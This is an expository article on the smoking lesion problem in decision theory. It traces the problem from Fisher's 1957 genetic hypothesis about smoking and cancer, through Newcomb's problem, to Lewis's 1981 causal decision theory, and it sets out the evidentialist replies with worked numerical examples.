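# Lewis's Causal Decision Theory and the Smoking Lesion Problem

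## From Fisher's smoking gene to a problem about choice, 1957 to 1980

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what the results will be. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but smokers still get it far more often than non-smokers because a hidden lesion (a patch of damaged tissue) tends to cause both smoking and cancer. A woman enjoys smoking, would much rather not have cancer, and cannot find out whether she has the lesion. The question is whether she should smoke.

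Most people think she should smoke, since the cigarettes will do her no harm. In 1981 the American philosopher David Lewis published a theory that supports this answer. It is a version of causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act one expects to bring about the best results. The main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. For this woman, learning that she is about to smoke would be terrible news, because it would suggest that she has the lesion. So a simple version of EDT seems to imply that she should give up a harmless pleasure for better news about something she cannot change. Critics of EDT count this as a refutation. Its defenders mostly reply that EDT, properly applied, also implies that she may smoke.

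The central idea of the smoking lesion problem began as a serious proposal about real smokers by R. A. Fisher, one of the most eminent statisticians of the twentieth century.

### Fisher's hypothesis

In the summer of 1957 the *British Medical Journal* called for a publicity campaign about the dangers of cigarettes. Ronald Fisher, a geneticist who had also developed many of the standard methods of statistics, wrote to object that nobody was discussing other possible explanations of the link between smoking and cancer. A reader, Robert McCurdy, answered that Fisher had not specified any. Fisher then proposed two in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957). The early stages of cancer, with their chronic inflammation, might lead people to smoke, or smoking and cancer might both be caused by the smoker's genotype, her genetic make-up.

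A common cause produces two effects that are correlated even though neither causes the other. For example, a drop in air pressure lowers the barometer reading and brings on a storm. Such a correlation can be mistaken for causation, a problem statisticians call "confounding". *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) presents the smoking lesion as a standard example.

Fisher claimed only that a genetic explanation was reasonable. He pointed out that strains of mice with different genes get cancer at different rates, and that the gene for blood group A makes stomach cancer more likely in people. He objected to the confidence of people who thought they already had the answer.

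A year later he had some data. If genes influence whether people smoke, identical twins, who have the same genes, should be more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported on male German twins whose records a colleague in Münster had sent him. Of 51 identical pairs, 33 had the same habits and 12 (24%) had distinctly different ones, such as a cigarette smoker and a non-smoker. Of 31 fraternal pairs, 11 had the same habits and 16 (52%) had distinctly different ones.

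An anonymous writer in the *New Scientist* objected that one-egg twins might imitate each other more than two-egg twins do. Fisher (1958) replied in *Cancer and Smoking* with records of female twins from Eliot Slater of the Maudsley Hospital in London. Smoking habits were similar in 44 of 53 one-egg pairs, compared with 9 of 18 two-egg pairs. If imitation were the explanation, one-egg twins who grew up apart should have been less alike than those who grew up together. But habits were similar in 23 of the 27 pairs who grew up apart (85%) and 21 of the 26 who grew up together (81%).

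This evidence supports only half of the hypothesis, though. The twin figures concerned smoking, and Fisher offered no figures linking the genes behind smoking to lung cancer. He wrote only that one would expect genetically different groups to get the disease at different rates.

The hypothesis did not last. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors reviewed the evidence in a report later reprinted as Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009), *Smoking and lung cancer*, and stressed how large the excess risk was among cigarette smokers. If smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, a gene that accounts for all of the difference must be at least ten times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a gene. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, it was the trend over time that discredited the hypothesis in the 1950s. Lung cancer had become much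 more common within a few decades, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher had already answered in 1957 that he never meant the genotype to explain the rise, and that smoking could not explain it either, since lung cancer was rising faster among men while smoking was rising faster among women. But lung cancer follows smoking by decades, and women had taken up smoking later than men. The most direct test is to compare one-egg twins of whom only one smokes. Such a study did not appear until 1996, and it found more lung cancer in the smokers. In *Genetic component of lung cancer*, a study of 15,924 pairs of American male twins, one-egg pairs were more likely than two-egg pairs to share a smoking habit, as Fisher would have predicted, but no more likely to share a death from lung cancer. Since smoking does cause lung cancer, the smoking lesion problem has to be set in an imagined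 world where it does not.

### From causes to choices

Tobacco companies liked the genetic explanation because, according to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. Schwarz points out that EDT appears not to justify continuing to smoke. If smoking is a sign of a cancer-causing gene, it is just as bad news as it would be if smoking itself caused cancer. Fisher's question was about causes, while the new question is what someone should do once she knows them.

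Philosophers came to that question by another route, through a puzzle that Robert Nozick got from the physicist William Newcomb and published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, a person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already examined her and forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out conditions that most writers leave unstated: the predictor cannot see the future, nobody can change the contents of the boxes after the forecast, and the person has plenty of time to reconsider.

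To see why the puzzle divides people, it helps to put numbers on it. An agent's credence in a proposition, written C, is her degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). C(outcome | A) is her credence in an outcome on the supposition that she does A. The news value of an act, V, is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by those credences:

V(A) = Σ C(outcome | A) × value of the outcome

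The Σ means adding up the products for all possible outcomes. The letter V comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they used it for how auspicious an act is, as distinct from how effective it is. EDT is the rule of choosing the act with the highest V.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the predictor right 99% of the time. Counting each dollar as one unit of value:

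- V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

According to EDT, then, she should take one box. The argument for taking both uses no probabilities. The million is either in the opaque box or not, her choice cannot change that, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both. This argument applies the principle of dominance. Eells's statement of the principle in *Rational Decision and Causality* includes a causal condition: if one act is better than another however things stand, and the choice between them does not causally affect how things stand, one should do the better act.

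Nozick argued that two respectable principles conflict, and Neal counts 57 years of debate without a consensus. The conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than chance, since on these payoffs V is higher for taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

The same 1969 paper contains a second, less famous case, which leads to the smoking lesion. A man knows that one of two men was his father, but not which. One had a fatal hereditary disease and a hereditary tendency to choose an intellectual life, and would have passed both on to any child. The other had neither. The son has to choose between an academic career and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers the academic career. Choosing it would be evidence that he has the disease. Nozick thought it would be absurd to choose baseball for that reason, because the son's parentage is already settled and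 playing baseball would not cure him if he has the disease.

This case has the same structure as Fisher's hypothesis, with the disease replacing lung cancer and the scholarly temperament replacing the urge to smoke. It also has the structure of Newcomb's problem, because something already fixed determines whether the agent gets the large good, and her act determines only whether she gets the small one. Philosophers now call such cases medical Newcomb problems.

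These cases are useful to critics of EDT because people disagree about them much less than about Newcomb's problem. Many thoughtful people would take only one box, and a defender of EDT can agree with them. The baseball career is much harder to defend. In 1982 Eells, who defended the evidential approach, observed that almost everyone agreed about what to do in the cases that Newcomb's puzzle had inspired. He thought the theory gave the right answers and its critics had misapplied it.

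### Who gave the smoker a lesion?

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the smoking lesion problem to Brian Skyrms's 1980 book *Causal Necessity*. That may not be quite right, because the lesion in Skyrms's book seems to have been in the wall of an artery, in a case about diet. In this case, the lesion causes hardening of the arteries and also leads people to eat more cholesterol, but the cholesterol itself does them no harm. Skyrms thought that someone who believes all this should not turn down eggs for breakfast.

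In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the smoker's lesion as "arterial". An artery is a strange place for a cause of lung cancer, but the description is easy to understand if the lesion came from a story about arteries. The philosophers involved knew of Fisher's hypothesis. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, list in their references both Skyrms's book and Fisher (1959), *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, a pamphlet that reprinted his letters. Someone seems to have combined Fisher's smokers with Skyrms's lesion, but who first did so remains unsettled.

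The problem does not require a lesion. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) uses a "smoking gene", and *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* keeps the name "Smoking Lesion" for a version in which the common cause is a gene variant. Some writers prefer an example without smoking. A forum comment, *Other alternatives to the Smoking Lesion Problem*, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that he used chewing gum and throat abscesses in earlier work because smoking does cause lung cancer in real life.

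### The case in numbers

The payoffs and cancer rates in the 2017 paper make the smoking lesion easy to compare with Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, whether or not she gets cancer. Not getting cancer is worth 1,000,000. That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Refrain | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Someone with the lesion gets cancer with probability 0.99, and someone without it with probability 0.01, whether or not they smoke. The lesion therefore screens off smoking from cancer, meaning that once we know whether a person has the lesion, learning that she smokes gives us no further evidence about whether she will get cancer.

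To calculate V one also needs to know how common the lesion is and how strongly it goes with smoking. The paper's statement of the problem includes neither figure, so two assumptions have to fill the gap. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 80% of the people with it smoke, against 20% of the people without it. (Nothing hangs on these exact numbers, which are there to keep the arithmetic short.)

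Picture 1,000 people. Of the 500 with the lesion, 400 smoke. Of the 500 without it, 100 smoke. So there are 500 smokers, of whom 400 have the lesion, and 500 non-smokers, of whom 100 have it. A smoker therefore has the lesion with probability 0.8 and a non-smoker with probability 0.2, which gives:

- P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794
- P(cancer | refrain) = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206

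Smokers in this world get cancer nearly four times as often as non-smokers, and no cigarette has harmed anyone. Now suppose the agent adopts these population statistics as her own credences and ignores anything she knows about her own desires. That is naive EDT, and the news values come out as follows:

- V(smoke) = 0.206 × 1,001,000 + 0.794 × 1,000 = 207,000
- V(refrain) = 0.794 × 1,000,000 + 0.206 × 0 = 794,000

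By naive EDT she should refrain unless smoking is worth more than 588,000 to her, and here it is worth only 1,000. She should refrain even if the correlation is much weaker. If 50.1% of the people with the lesion smoked and 49.9% of the people without it, the gap in cancer rates would shrink to about 0.2 percentage points. V would still be higher for refraining, since 0.2% of 1,000,000 is about 2,000, which is more than the 1,000 that smoking is worth. Other authors' figures give the same result. In Schwarz's version V is −7 for smoking and −2 for refraining, and in the "smoking gene" version it is −19 and −2.

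Her doubtful step is applying the population's statistics to herself. An 80% chance of having the lesion is right for a smoker if we know nothing else about her. But this agent knows that she enjoys smoking, and the lesion causes a taste for smoking, so she may already have most of the evidence that she has the lesion before she decides whether to smoke. Evidentialists later based their best-known reply, the tickle defence, on this idea. Lewis instead thought the mistake was letting the probability of the lesion vary with the act at all.

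## Lewis's theory of 1981 and why it says to smoke

In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis described a general pattern of choice that covers the smoking lesion, Newcomb's problem and Nozick's case of the academic son. Someone can take or leave a small good. She may also suffer a great evil, but she is convinced that nothing she does now affects whether she will. Some earlier state, also beyond her control, would tend both to make her take the good and to bring on the evil. Lewis thought it obvious that she should take the good.

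### How strong the correlation has to be

Let G be the proposition that she takes the good, and E the proposition that she suffers the evil. The good adds g to the value of an outcome, the evil subtracts e, and an outcome with neither counts as zero. The news values are then:

- V(take) = g − e × C(E | G)
- V(decline) = −e × C(E | not-G)

Declining has the higher V exactly when

C(E | G) − C(E | not-G) > g/e

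The left-hand side measures how strongly taking the good is evidence of the evil. The right-hand side is the size of the good divided by the size of the evil.

In the smoking lesion, g is 1,000 and e is 1,000,000, so the threshold is 0.001. Naive EDT uses cancer rates of 0.794 and 0.206, which differ by 0.588, or 588 times the threshold. In Newcomb's problem, the "evil" is missing out on the million, and the difference is 2a − 1 for a predictor who is right with probability a. This exceeds 0.001 when a exceeds 0.5005, hence the figure of 50.05%.

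The low threshold mattered to Lewis because some philosophers had refused to learn anything from Newcomb's original story. To believe in a nearly perfect predictor, one has to imagine someone detecting the whole vast combination of causes behind a person's choice. Lewis replied that a small difference causes the same problem for EDT as long as it exceeds g/e, and small differences occur in ordinary medicine. He listed eating eggs, smoking and loafing as pleasures that could each appear in such a case, and credited earlier discussions by Skyrms, Nozick and Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book gave EDT its best-known form. The paper gives smoking no special treatment, and Lewis used eggs as his example when he discussed a possible defence of EDT.

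### Playing the ostrich

Lewis says that a person who declines something good for fear of bad news is playing the ostrich. If she has the lesion, refusing a cigarette will not remove it. She would only be acting as people without the lesion more often act. All she gains is protection from the bad news, and Lewis stipulated that her dismay at the news is not a significant harm in its own right. He concluded that a theory on which she should decline "stands refuted", though he granted that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him about Newcomb problems.

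The ostrich had appeared nine years earlier in *Letter to David Lewis*, by Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who worked on the logic of "if". Stalnaker (1980) wrote that only an ostrich would treat the evidence an act provides as a reason for doing it. He added that someone who has taken both boxes should bet that the million is not there, but that this gives her no reason to wish she had chosen differently, since another choice would have changed only the fair odds and not the facts. Similarly, if smoking is evidence of the lesion for our smoker, she should think her prospects look worse once she has lit up, even though she did the right thing.

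Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis's charge against EDT is right but that Newcomb's problem does not prove it. People still disagree about how many boxes to take. Functional decision theory, which evaluates the output of the agent's decision procedure and not just her individual act, also favours taking one box, and does so without valuing good news for its own sake.

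In a different case they offer, John's captors flip a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

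If he does not pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he pays, the lights in the two rounds are either both red or green and then red. Two red lights leave his credence at 0.9, because he rigged the second one. A green and a red cancel out and leave it at 0.5. He cannot tell which round he is in, so his credence ends up somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying is therefore better news than not paying, and according to EDT he should pay, although the money's only effect is to make the signal less reliable.

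This looks much more like burying one's head in the sand than taking one box does. But Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the reasoning depends on a contested view about how to update one's beliefs when one does not know what time it is. On a rival view, John learns only that he sees red at least once when he sees red now, and then paying does not improve the news. They also note that the philosopher Arif Ahmed has a narrower idea of an ostrich, as someone who would take a pill to make herself believe everything is fine; EDT does not recommend taking that pill.

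The smoking lesion avoids the trouble with Newcomb's problem, because hardly anyone wants to defend refraining.

### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis replaced V with a measure that excludes whatever an act indicates but does not cause. He built it from dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the agent's present acts do or do not causally influence the things that matter to her. Because each account is complete, exactly one of them is true.

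In Lewis's own example, he can brush a cat called Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, softly or not at all. One hypothesis is that Bruce would purr loudly if brushed, softly if stroked and not at all if left alone, in which case Lewis has full control over the purring. Another is that Bruce would stay silent whatever Lewis did. With three possible results for each of three acts, there are 27 hypotheses of this kind, though some deserve very little credence.

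For the smoker, just two hypotheses matter. Either she has the lesion, and her chance of cancer is 0.99 whether or not she smokes, or she does not have it, and her chance is 0.01 whether or not she smokes. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis, Lewis defined the causal expected utility of an act A as

U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(AK)

Here V(AK) is the value she expects if she does A and K is true. Lewis's version of CDT is the rule of choosing an act with the highest U.

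The formula for V can take almost the same form, and Isaacs and Levinstein set the two side by side to bring out the difference:

V(A) = Σ C(K | A) × V(AK)

V weights each dependency hypothesis by her credence in it given that she does A, while U uses her unconditional credence. Lewis leaves the act out of the weights because dependency hypotheses specify the agent's influence over other things, "but over them he has no influence" (quoted in Gallow 2024, *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*). Her act may be evidence about which K is true, but it cannot make one true, so a weight that varied with the act would give her credit for something she did not bring about.

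When an act gives no evidence about the dependency hypotheses, C(K | A) equals C(K), and V and U are equal. This is true of most everyday decisions, so Lewis could say that the noncausal theory is usually good enough.

Lewis expressed dependency hypotheses with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if the agent did one thing or another. Some counterfactuals could also bring the bad news back into the calculation. Suppose the smoker reasons: "If I refrained, that would be because I lacked the urge, so I would probably not have the lesion, so I would probably stay healthy." This is a back-tracking counterfactual, which runs from an imagined act back to a different cause and then forward to that cause's other effects. If dependency hypotheses could include such statements, her health would seem to depend on her smoking when it does not.

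Lewis therefore excluded back-tracking counterfactuals. In his example, he believes that he would stroke Bruce only when in a mood that makes Bruce purr by "emotional telepathy". It may then be true, in the back-tracking sense, that Bruce would purr if Lewis stroked him, but the stroking has no influence on the purring. The counterfactuals that Lewis allowed hold the past fixed (or very nearly) and describe what the act itself would change.

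### Working out the smoker's case

If she has the lesion, smoking is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, and refraining is worth 10,000. If she does not have it, smoking is worth 991,000 and refraining 990,000. At even credence in the lesion:

- U(smoke) = 0.5 × 11,000 + 0.5 × 991,000 = 501,000
- U(refrain) = 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 990,000 = 500,000

The even credence is not doing any work here. Her prospects get much worse as she becomes more confident that she has the lesion, but they get worse by the same amount for both acts:

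| Credence in the lesion | U(smoke) | U(refrain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 795,000 | 794,000 |
| 0.5 | 501,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.8 | 207,000 | 206,000 |

The naive news values from earlier, 207,000 for smoking and 794,000 for refraining, are in different rows of this table. Naive EDT compares smoking by a woman who probably has the lesion with refraining by a woman who probably does not. Lewis's theory compares the two acts within one row, because the same woman is choosing between them.

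Smoking is better by 1,000 under each hypothesis, so dominance gives the verdict without any credences. But dominance arguments can fail when the states depend on the acts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who notices that not studying is more fun whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to hold "pass" and "fail" fixed while comparing the acts, when passing depends on studying. Dependency hypotheses are safe to hold fixed because they already include whatever influence the agent has.

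The same textbook has an argument about Newcomb's problem that also applies well to the smoking lesion. In this version, a friend who wants the best for the smoker has seen a scan of her. The friend will advise her to smoke whether or not the scan shows the lesion. The smoker knows this, so she can follow the advice without hearing it.

The size of her pleasure does not matter either, so long as there is some. Even if smoking were worth only one unit to her, U would still be higher for smoking, and according to CDT she would be irrational to refrain. If she were indifferent, the two acts would have the same U and she could do either. If she disliked smoking, she should refrain.

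### What if she might have some influence?

So far the two dependency hypotheses have matched the presence and absence of the lesion, but Lewis warned against treating the hypotheses as identical to those conditions. He discussed a theory by Skyrms, in which the agent averages over the factors outside her influence, and asked what "factors" meant. On a narrow reading, they are particular conditions such as lesions. But an agent may be unsure whether a lesion is outside her influence. If that doubt removes the lesion from the factors held fixed, its misleading correlation with smoking can affect the calculation again.

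Suppose our smoker thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that, if she has the lesion, refraining would cure it. "I have the lesion" is then no longer a complete dependency hypothesis. She has to divide it into "I have it and it will stay whatever I do" and "I have it and it would go if I refrained". She may be unsure which is true, but she cannot rationally think that she can influence which is true. If her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5, the possible cure adds 0.5 × 0.001 × 980,000 = 490 to U(refrain), so U(smoke) is still higher by 510. Lewis thought that V-maximising goes wrong for her for much the same reason as it does for someone who is sure she cannot affect the lesion.

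He also pointed out that dependency hypotheses hold partly because of the laws of nature, which an agent can be unsure of. For smokers, this uncertainty matters most. In his 1972 letter, Stalnaker imagined a man who thinks the link between smoking and cancer is equally likely to be due to a genetic common cause or to smoking causing cancer. Stalnaker thought the man should use the probability that he would get cancer if he smoked, not the probability of cancer given that he smokes. Stalnaker gave no payoffs, but the numbers used here can be applied to a similar case.

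Let q be the smoker's credence that smoking raises her risk of cancer by 0.1. (A risk of 0.99 has no room to rise by that much, so take the increase to be 0.2 if she lacks the lesion and zero if she has it, which averages 0.1 at even credence.) Assume that q is the same whether or not she has the lesion. Then:

- U(smoke) = 501,000 − 100,000 × q
- U(refrain) = 500,000

She should refrain once q exceeds 0.01, because a one per cent suspicion that cigarettes do this much harm cancels out the whole pleasure of smoking. At Stalnaker's even odds, U(smoke) is 451,000 and refraining is better by 49,000. Anyone who knows the real evidence is far more than one per cent confident of the harm, so CDT does not justify smoking in the actual world.

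### Gibbard and Harper's version

Lewis was not the first to publish a theory of this kind. Stalnaker had suggested weighting each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent did the act, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it was Gibbard and Harper who developed the idea and made it public in 1978. In their version,

U(A) = Σ C(if A were done, the outcome would follow) × value of the outcome

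If the smoker's credence that she has the lesion is 0.5, her credence that she will get cancer is also 0.5. Smoking makes no difference to whether she gets cancer, so her credence that she would get cancer if she smoked is 0.5 too. U(smoke) is then 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000, the same as before.

Gallow proves that the two formulas always agree if there is a fact about which outcome each act would lead to and the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Problems arise when there is no such fact. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land. Then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, so the agent gives both zero credence, and this terrible bet gets a U of zero, which is no worse than turning it down.

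Lewis did not believe that there is always a fact about what outcome an act would have, so he let dependency hypotheses specify the chances that each act would give to the outcomes. The coin would have an even chance of landing heads, and the bet has an expected loss of $99.50. His hypotheses about the smoker likewise specify her chance of cancer, not whether she would get it. He had misgivings about assuming that even the chances are always determinate, and he proposed that part of the theory much more tentatively than the rule of maximising U.

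Gallow is answering Brian Hedden, who argued in 2023 that a theory built on counterfactuals is different from a causal one, and better. In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and somebody else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whatever you do, so there is no point in throwing. Gallow agrees, and replies that "causal" in causal decision theory was always mainly about what an agent can influence. The usual slogan, that one should choose the act expected to bring about the best results, is therefore slightly loose. This makes no difference in the smoking case, because smoking neither causes the smoker's cancer nor influences whether she gets it.

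## The evidentialist replies, from Eells to Ahmed and after

Lewis brought causation into decision theory, but evidentialists had a reason not to follow him. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz points out that philosophers understand probability much better than causation, so a theory of choice that needs only probabilities has an advantage. Evidentialists therefore tried to show that EDT also favours smoking once the smoker takes account of what she knows about herself.

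### The tickle defence

The defence starts from the most obvious way the lesion could make people smoke, which is by making them want to. A woman who wants a cigarette can usually tell that she does before she decides whether to smoke. If she believes the story about the lesion, noticing the desire (the "tickle") is bad news, because it means that she probably has the lesion. But smoking would give her no further evidence of the lesion, since people with that desire tend to smoke whether or not they have the lesion. If she notices no desire, that is good news, and smoking would not change it. Either way, her credence that she will get cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so the only relevant difference between the two acts is the pleasure of smoking.

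To put numbers on this, suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel the desire, against 10% of people without it. Suppose also that 87.5% of those who feel it smoke, against 12.5% of the rest. (These figures are as arbitrary as the earlier ones, which they reproduce: 80% of people with the lesion smoke, and 20% of people without it.) A woman who feels the desire then has the lesion with probability 0.9, so her probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, whether she smokes or not. The news values are:

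- V(smoke) = 0.108 × 1,001,000 + 0.892 × 1,000 = 109,000
- V(refrain) = 0.108 × 1,000,000 + 0.892 × 0 = 108,000

EDT now favours smoking by 1,000, the same margin as in Lewis's theory. Smokers in this population still get cancer nearly four times as often as non-smokers, but that is because 87.5% of smokers feel the desire and only 12.5% of non-smokers do. Among people who feel it, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate.

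### Eells's general version

Ellery Eells developed a more general defence in 1981 and 1982 that does not depend on a felt urge. A rational agent's beliefs, desires and decision rule determine what she does. Eells assumed that a common cause such as the lesion could affect her beliefs and desires, but not which decision rule she uses. So if we hold her beliefs and desires fixed, the lesion makes no difference to what she chooses. If she also knows what she believes and wants, she learns nothing new about the lesion from her choice. Philosophers call this the metatickle defence because the agent's evidence is her knowledge of her own mind rather than a sensation.

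As Neal notes, Eells distinguished an agent's beliefs about a randomly selected person from her beliefs about herself. Only her beliefs about herself should guide her choice, so she should not simply adopt the 80% chance that a random smoker has the lesion.

In the 1982 version, Eells also assumed that the common cause screens off its two effects from each other, as the lesion does here. Eells and Sober dropped that assumption in 1986. They concluded that the defence makes only weak assumptions about rational deliberation and none about the nature of causality.

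### How well must she know herself?

Lewis had already answered the tickle defence in his 1981 paper. He accepted that a fully rational agent would not face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act. Lewis quoted E. M. Forster: "How can I tell what I think till I see what I say?" Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also rejected the defence in their 1983 article "Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong".

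With the payoffs used here, the smoker would need to know herself extremely well. EDT favours refraining if smoking raises her probability of cancer by more than 0.001. Having the lesion raises that probability by 0.98, so smoking only has to raise her probability of having the lesion by more than 0.001/0.98, or about 0.00102.

Even a tiny correlation between the lesion and smoking among people who feel the desire is enough to do this. Suppose that 87.52% of these people smoke if they have the lesion and 87.38% if they don't, perhaps because the lesion also makes people slightly more impulsive. Then smoking is still evidence of the lesion after she has taken her desire into account, and refraining has the higher V.

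Uncertainty about the desire has the same effect. Suppose that she is 99% sure she feels it, and that whether people smoke depends on their actual desire, not on the desire they think they have. Smoking would then be evidence that she has the desire, and refraining would be evidence that she had misread herself. Her probability of having the lesion would be about 0.05 higher given smoking than given refraining, so V would be nearly 50,000 higher for refraining. EDT would favour smoking only if she were more than 99.98% sure of her desire.

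### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey proposed a different repair, ratifiability, in the 1983 second edition of his book on EDT. A choice is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer to carry it out, supposing she has decided on it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes this as conditioning on having decided.

Suppose the smoker knows only the population's statistics, and gives her decision to smoke or refrain the evidential weight that the act had before. If she has decided to refrain, her probability of having the lesion is 0.2. Refraining is then worth 794,000 and smoking 795,000, so refraining is not ratifiable. If she has decided to smoke, the probability is 0.8, and smoking is worth 207,000 and refraining 206,000. Smoking is therefore the only ratifiable choice. These comparisons are the same as those in Lewis's theory when her credence that she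 has the lesion is 0.2 or 0.8.

This works only if the lesion influences the decision and not what happens between the decision and the act. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the gene also affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do so. In that case, smoking is evidence of the gene even for someone who has already decided. An evidentialist can reply, as Arif Ahmed did, that such a person is really choosing between refraining and trying to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so EDT favours trying.

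Vassend objects that the tickle defence and ratifiability both copy causal reasoning. He says the evidentialist in effect looks for whatever confounds the link between act and outcome, then holds it fixed. The objection seems fairer to Jeffrey than to Eells. In Eells's version, the smoker takes her desire into account because she knows about it, and any theory that uses an agent's credences should let her use everything she knows. Under Jeffrey's ratifiability, she holds fixed a decision she has not yet made, which needs further justification.

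### Price on the agent's point of view

Huw Price has defended EDT since 1986 by asking which probabilities an agent should use while she deliberates. The population's statistics describe people whose smoking had its usual causes, including the lesion, but a woman who is still deciding whether to smoke treats the act as up to her. Price's argument does not require her to notice a desire to smoke.

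In 1991 Price applied this defence of EDT to the theory of causation, and two years later he and Peter Menzies defined an "agent probability" as the probability of an outcome on the supposition that the agent brings about the act from scratch, as a free act. If the smoker supposes this about smoking, she is not supposing that the lesion led her to smoke, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. Anything still correlated with smoking must be something that smoking brings about. If her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5, it stays at 0.5 whether she supposes that she smokes or that she refrains. The ordinary formula for V then gives 501,000 for smoking and 500,000 for refraining, the same values as U in Lewis's theory.

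To a causalist, this will look like CDT under another name. The version of CDT that Vassend uses also cuts an act off from its usual causes before asking what would follow from it. Price agrees that the two theories are close, but thinks causalists explain the connection the wrong way round. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he treats it as part of the definition of causation that an agent's causal beliefs constrain the conditional credences that EDT uses. He models this on Lewis's account of chance, on which part of what makes something a chance is that knowing it should guide our credences. On Price's view, if the smoker is sure that smoking does not cause cancer, she should not use credences on which refraining looks like a way to avoid cancer.

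Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, use an example of Michael Dummett's to show where this view differs from Lewis's. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill, and months of investigation reveal no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for saying it. The envelope's contents are already fixed, so a causalist of Lewis's kind would stay silent and save the money. Dummett thought it would be rational to say "Click!", and Price and Liu argue that causalists cannot simply assume that he is wrong about what causes what. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion is an ordinary explanation of the correlation. Price therefore sides with the causalists in realistic medical cases and with the evidentialists in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem.

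*Egan and Agents* discusses Price's defence and reaches similar numbers by a more openly artificial method. It proposes that the agent first hold fixed a feature that matters to her, is correlated with her act and does not causally depend on it, such as the lesion in the smoker's case. If this shows that EDT is misleading her, she should put "fictive" credences into the formula, which make the feature equally likely whatever she does. Price thinks she should really have these equal credences while deliberating, whereas *Egan and Agents* uses them to correct the credences she has. The correction more plausibly describes people who do see their smoking as a symptom, but it openly uses causal information, which many evidentialists hoped to avoid.

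### Ahmed on Susan's choice

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed calls the smoker Susan and thinks it clear that she should smoke. He endorses the tickle defence and concludes that EDT also recommends smoking. If Susan can tell whether she has the tickle, the two theories recommend the same act, so her case cannot help us choose between them. A case counts against EDT only if her act is still evidence after she has taken account of what she knows, and refraining is plainly wrong. Ahmed does not think any realistic medical case meets both conditions.

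Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever". Nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke, and he doubts that they get there by working out what her desire screens off. They may just see that smoking will not hurt her. An evidentialist could answer that a decision theory has to recommend the right acts but need not describe how most people recognise them.

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, which discusses Ahmed's chapter, Schwarz is more worried about the assumption of self-knowledge. Ahmed hints that an agent who does not know her own credences and utilities could not apply a decision rule. Schwarz replies that she does not have to, because EDT requires only that she choose an act that maximises V relative to her actual beliefs and desires. She might do this reliably without knowing what they are.

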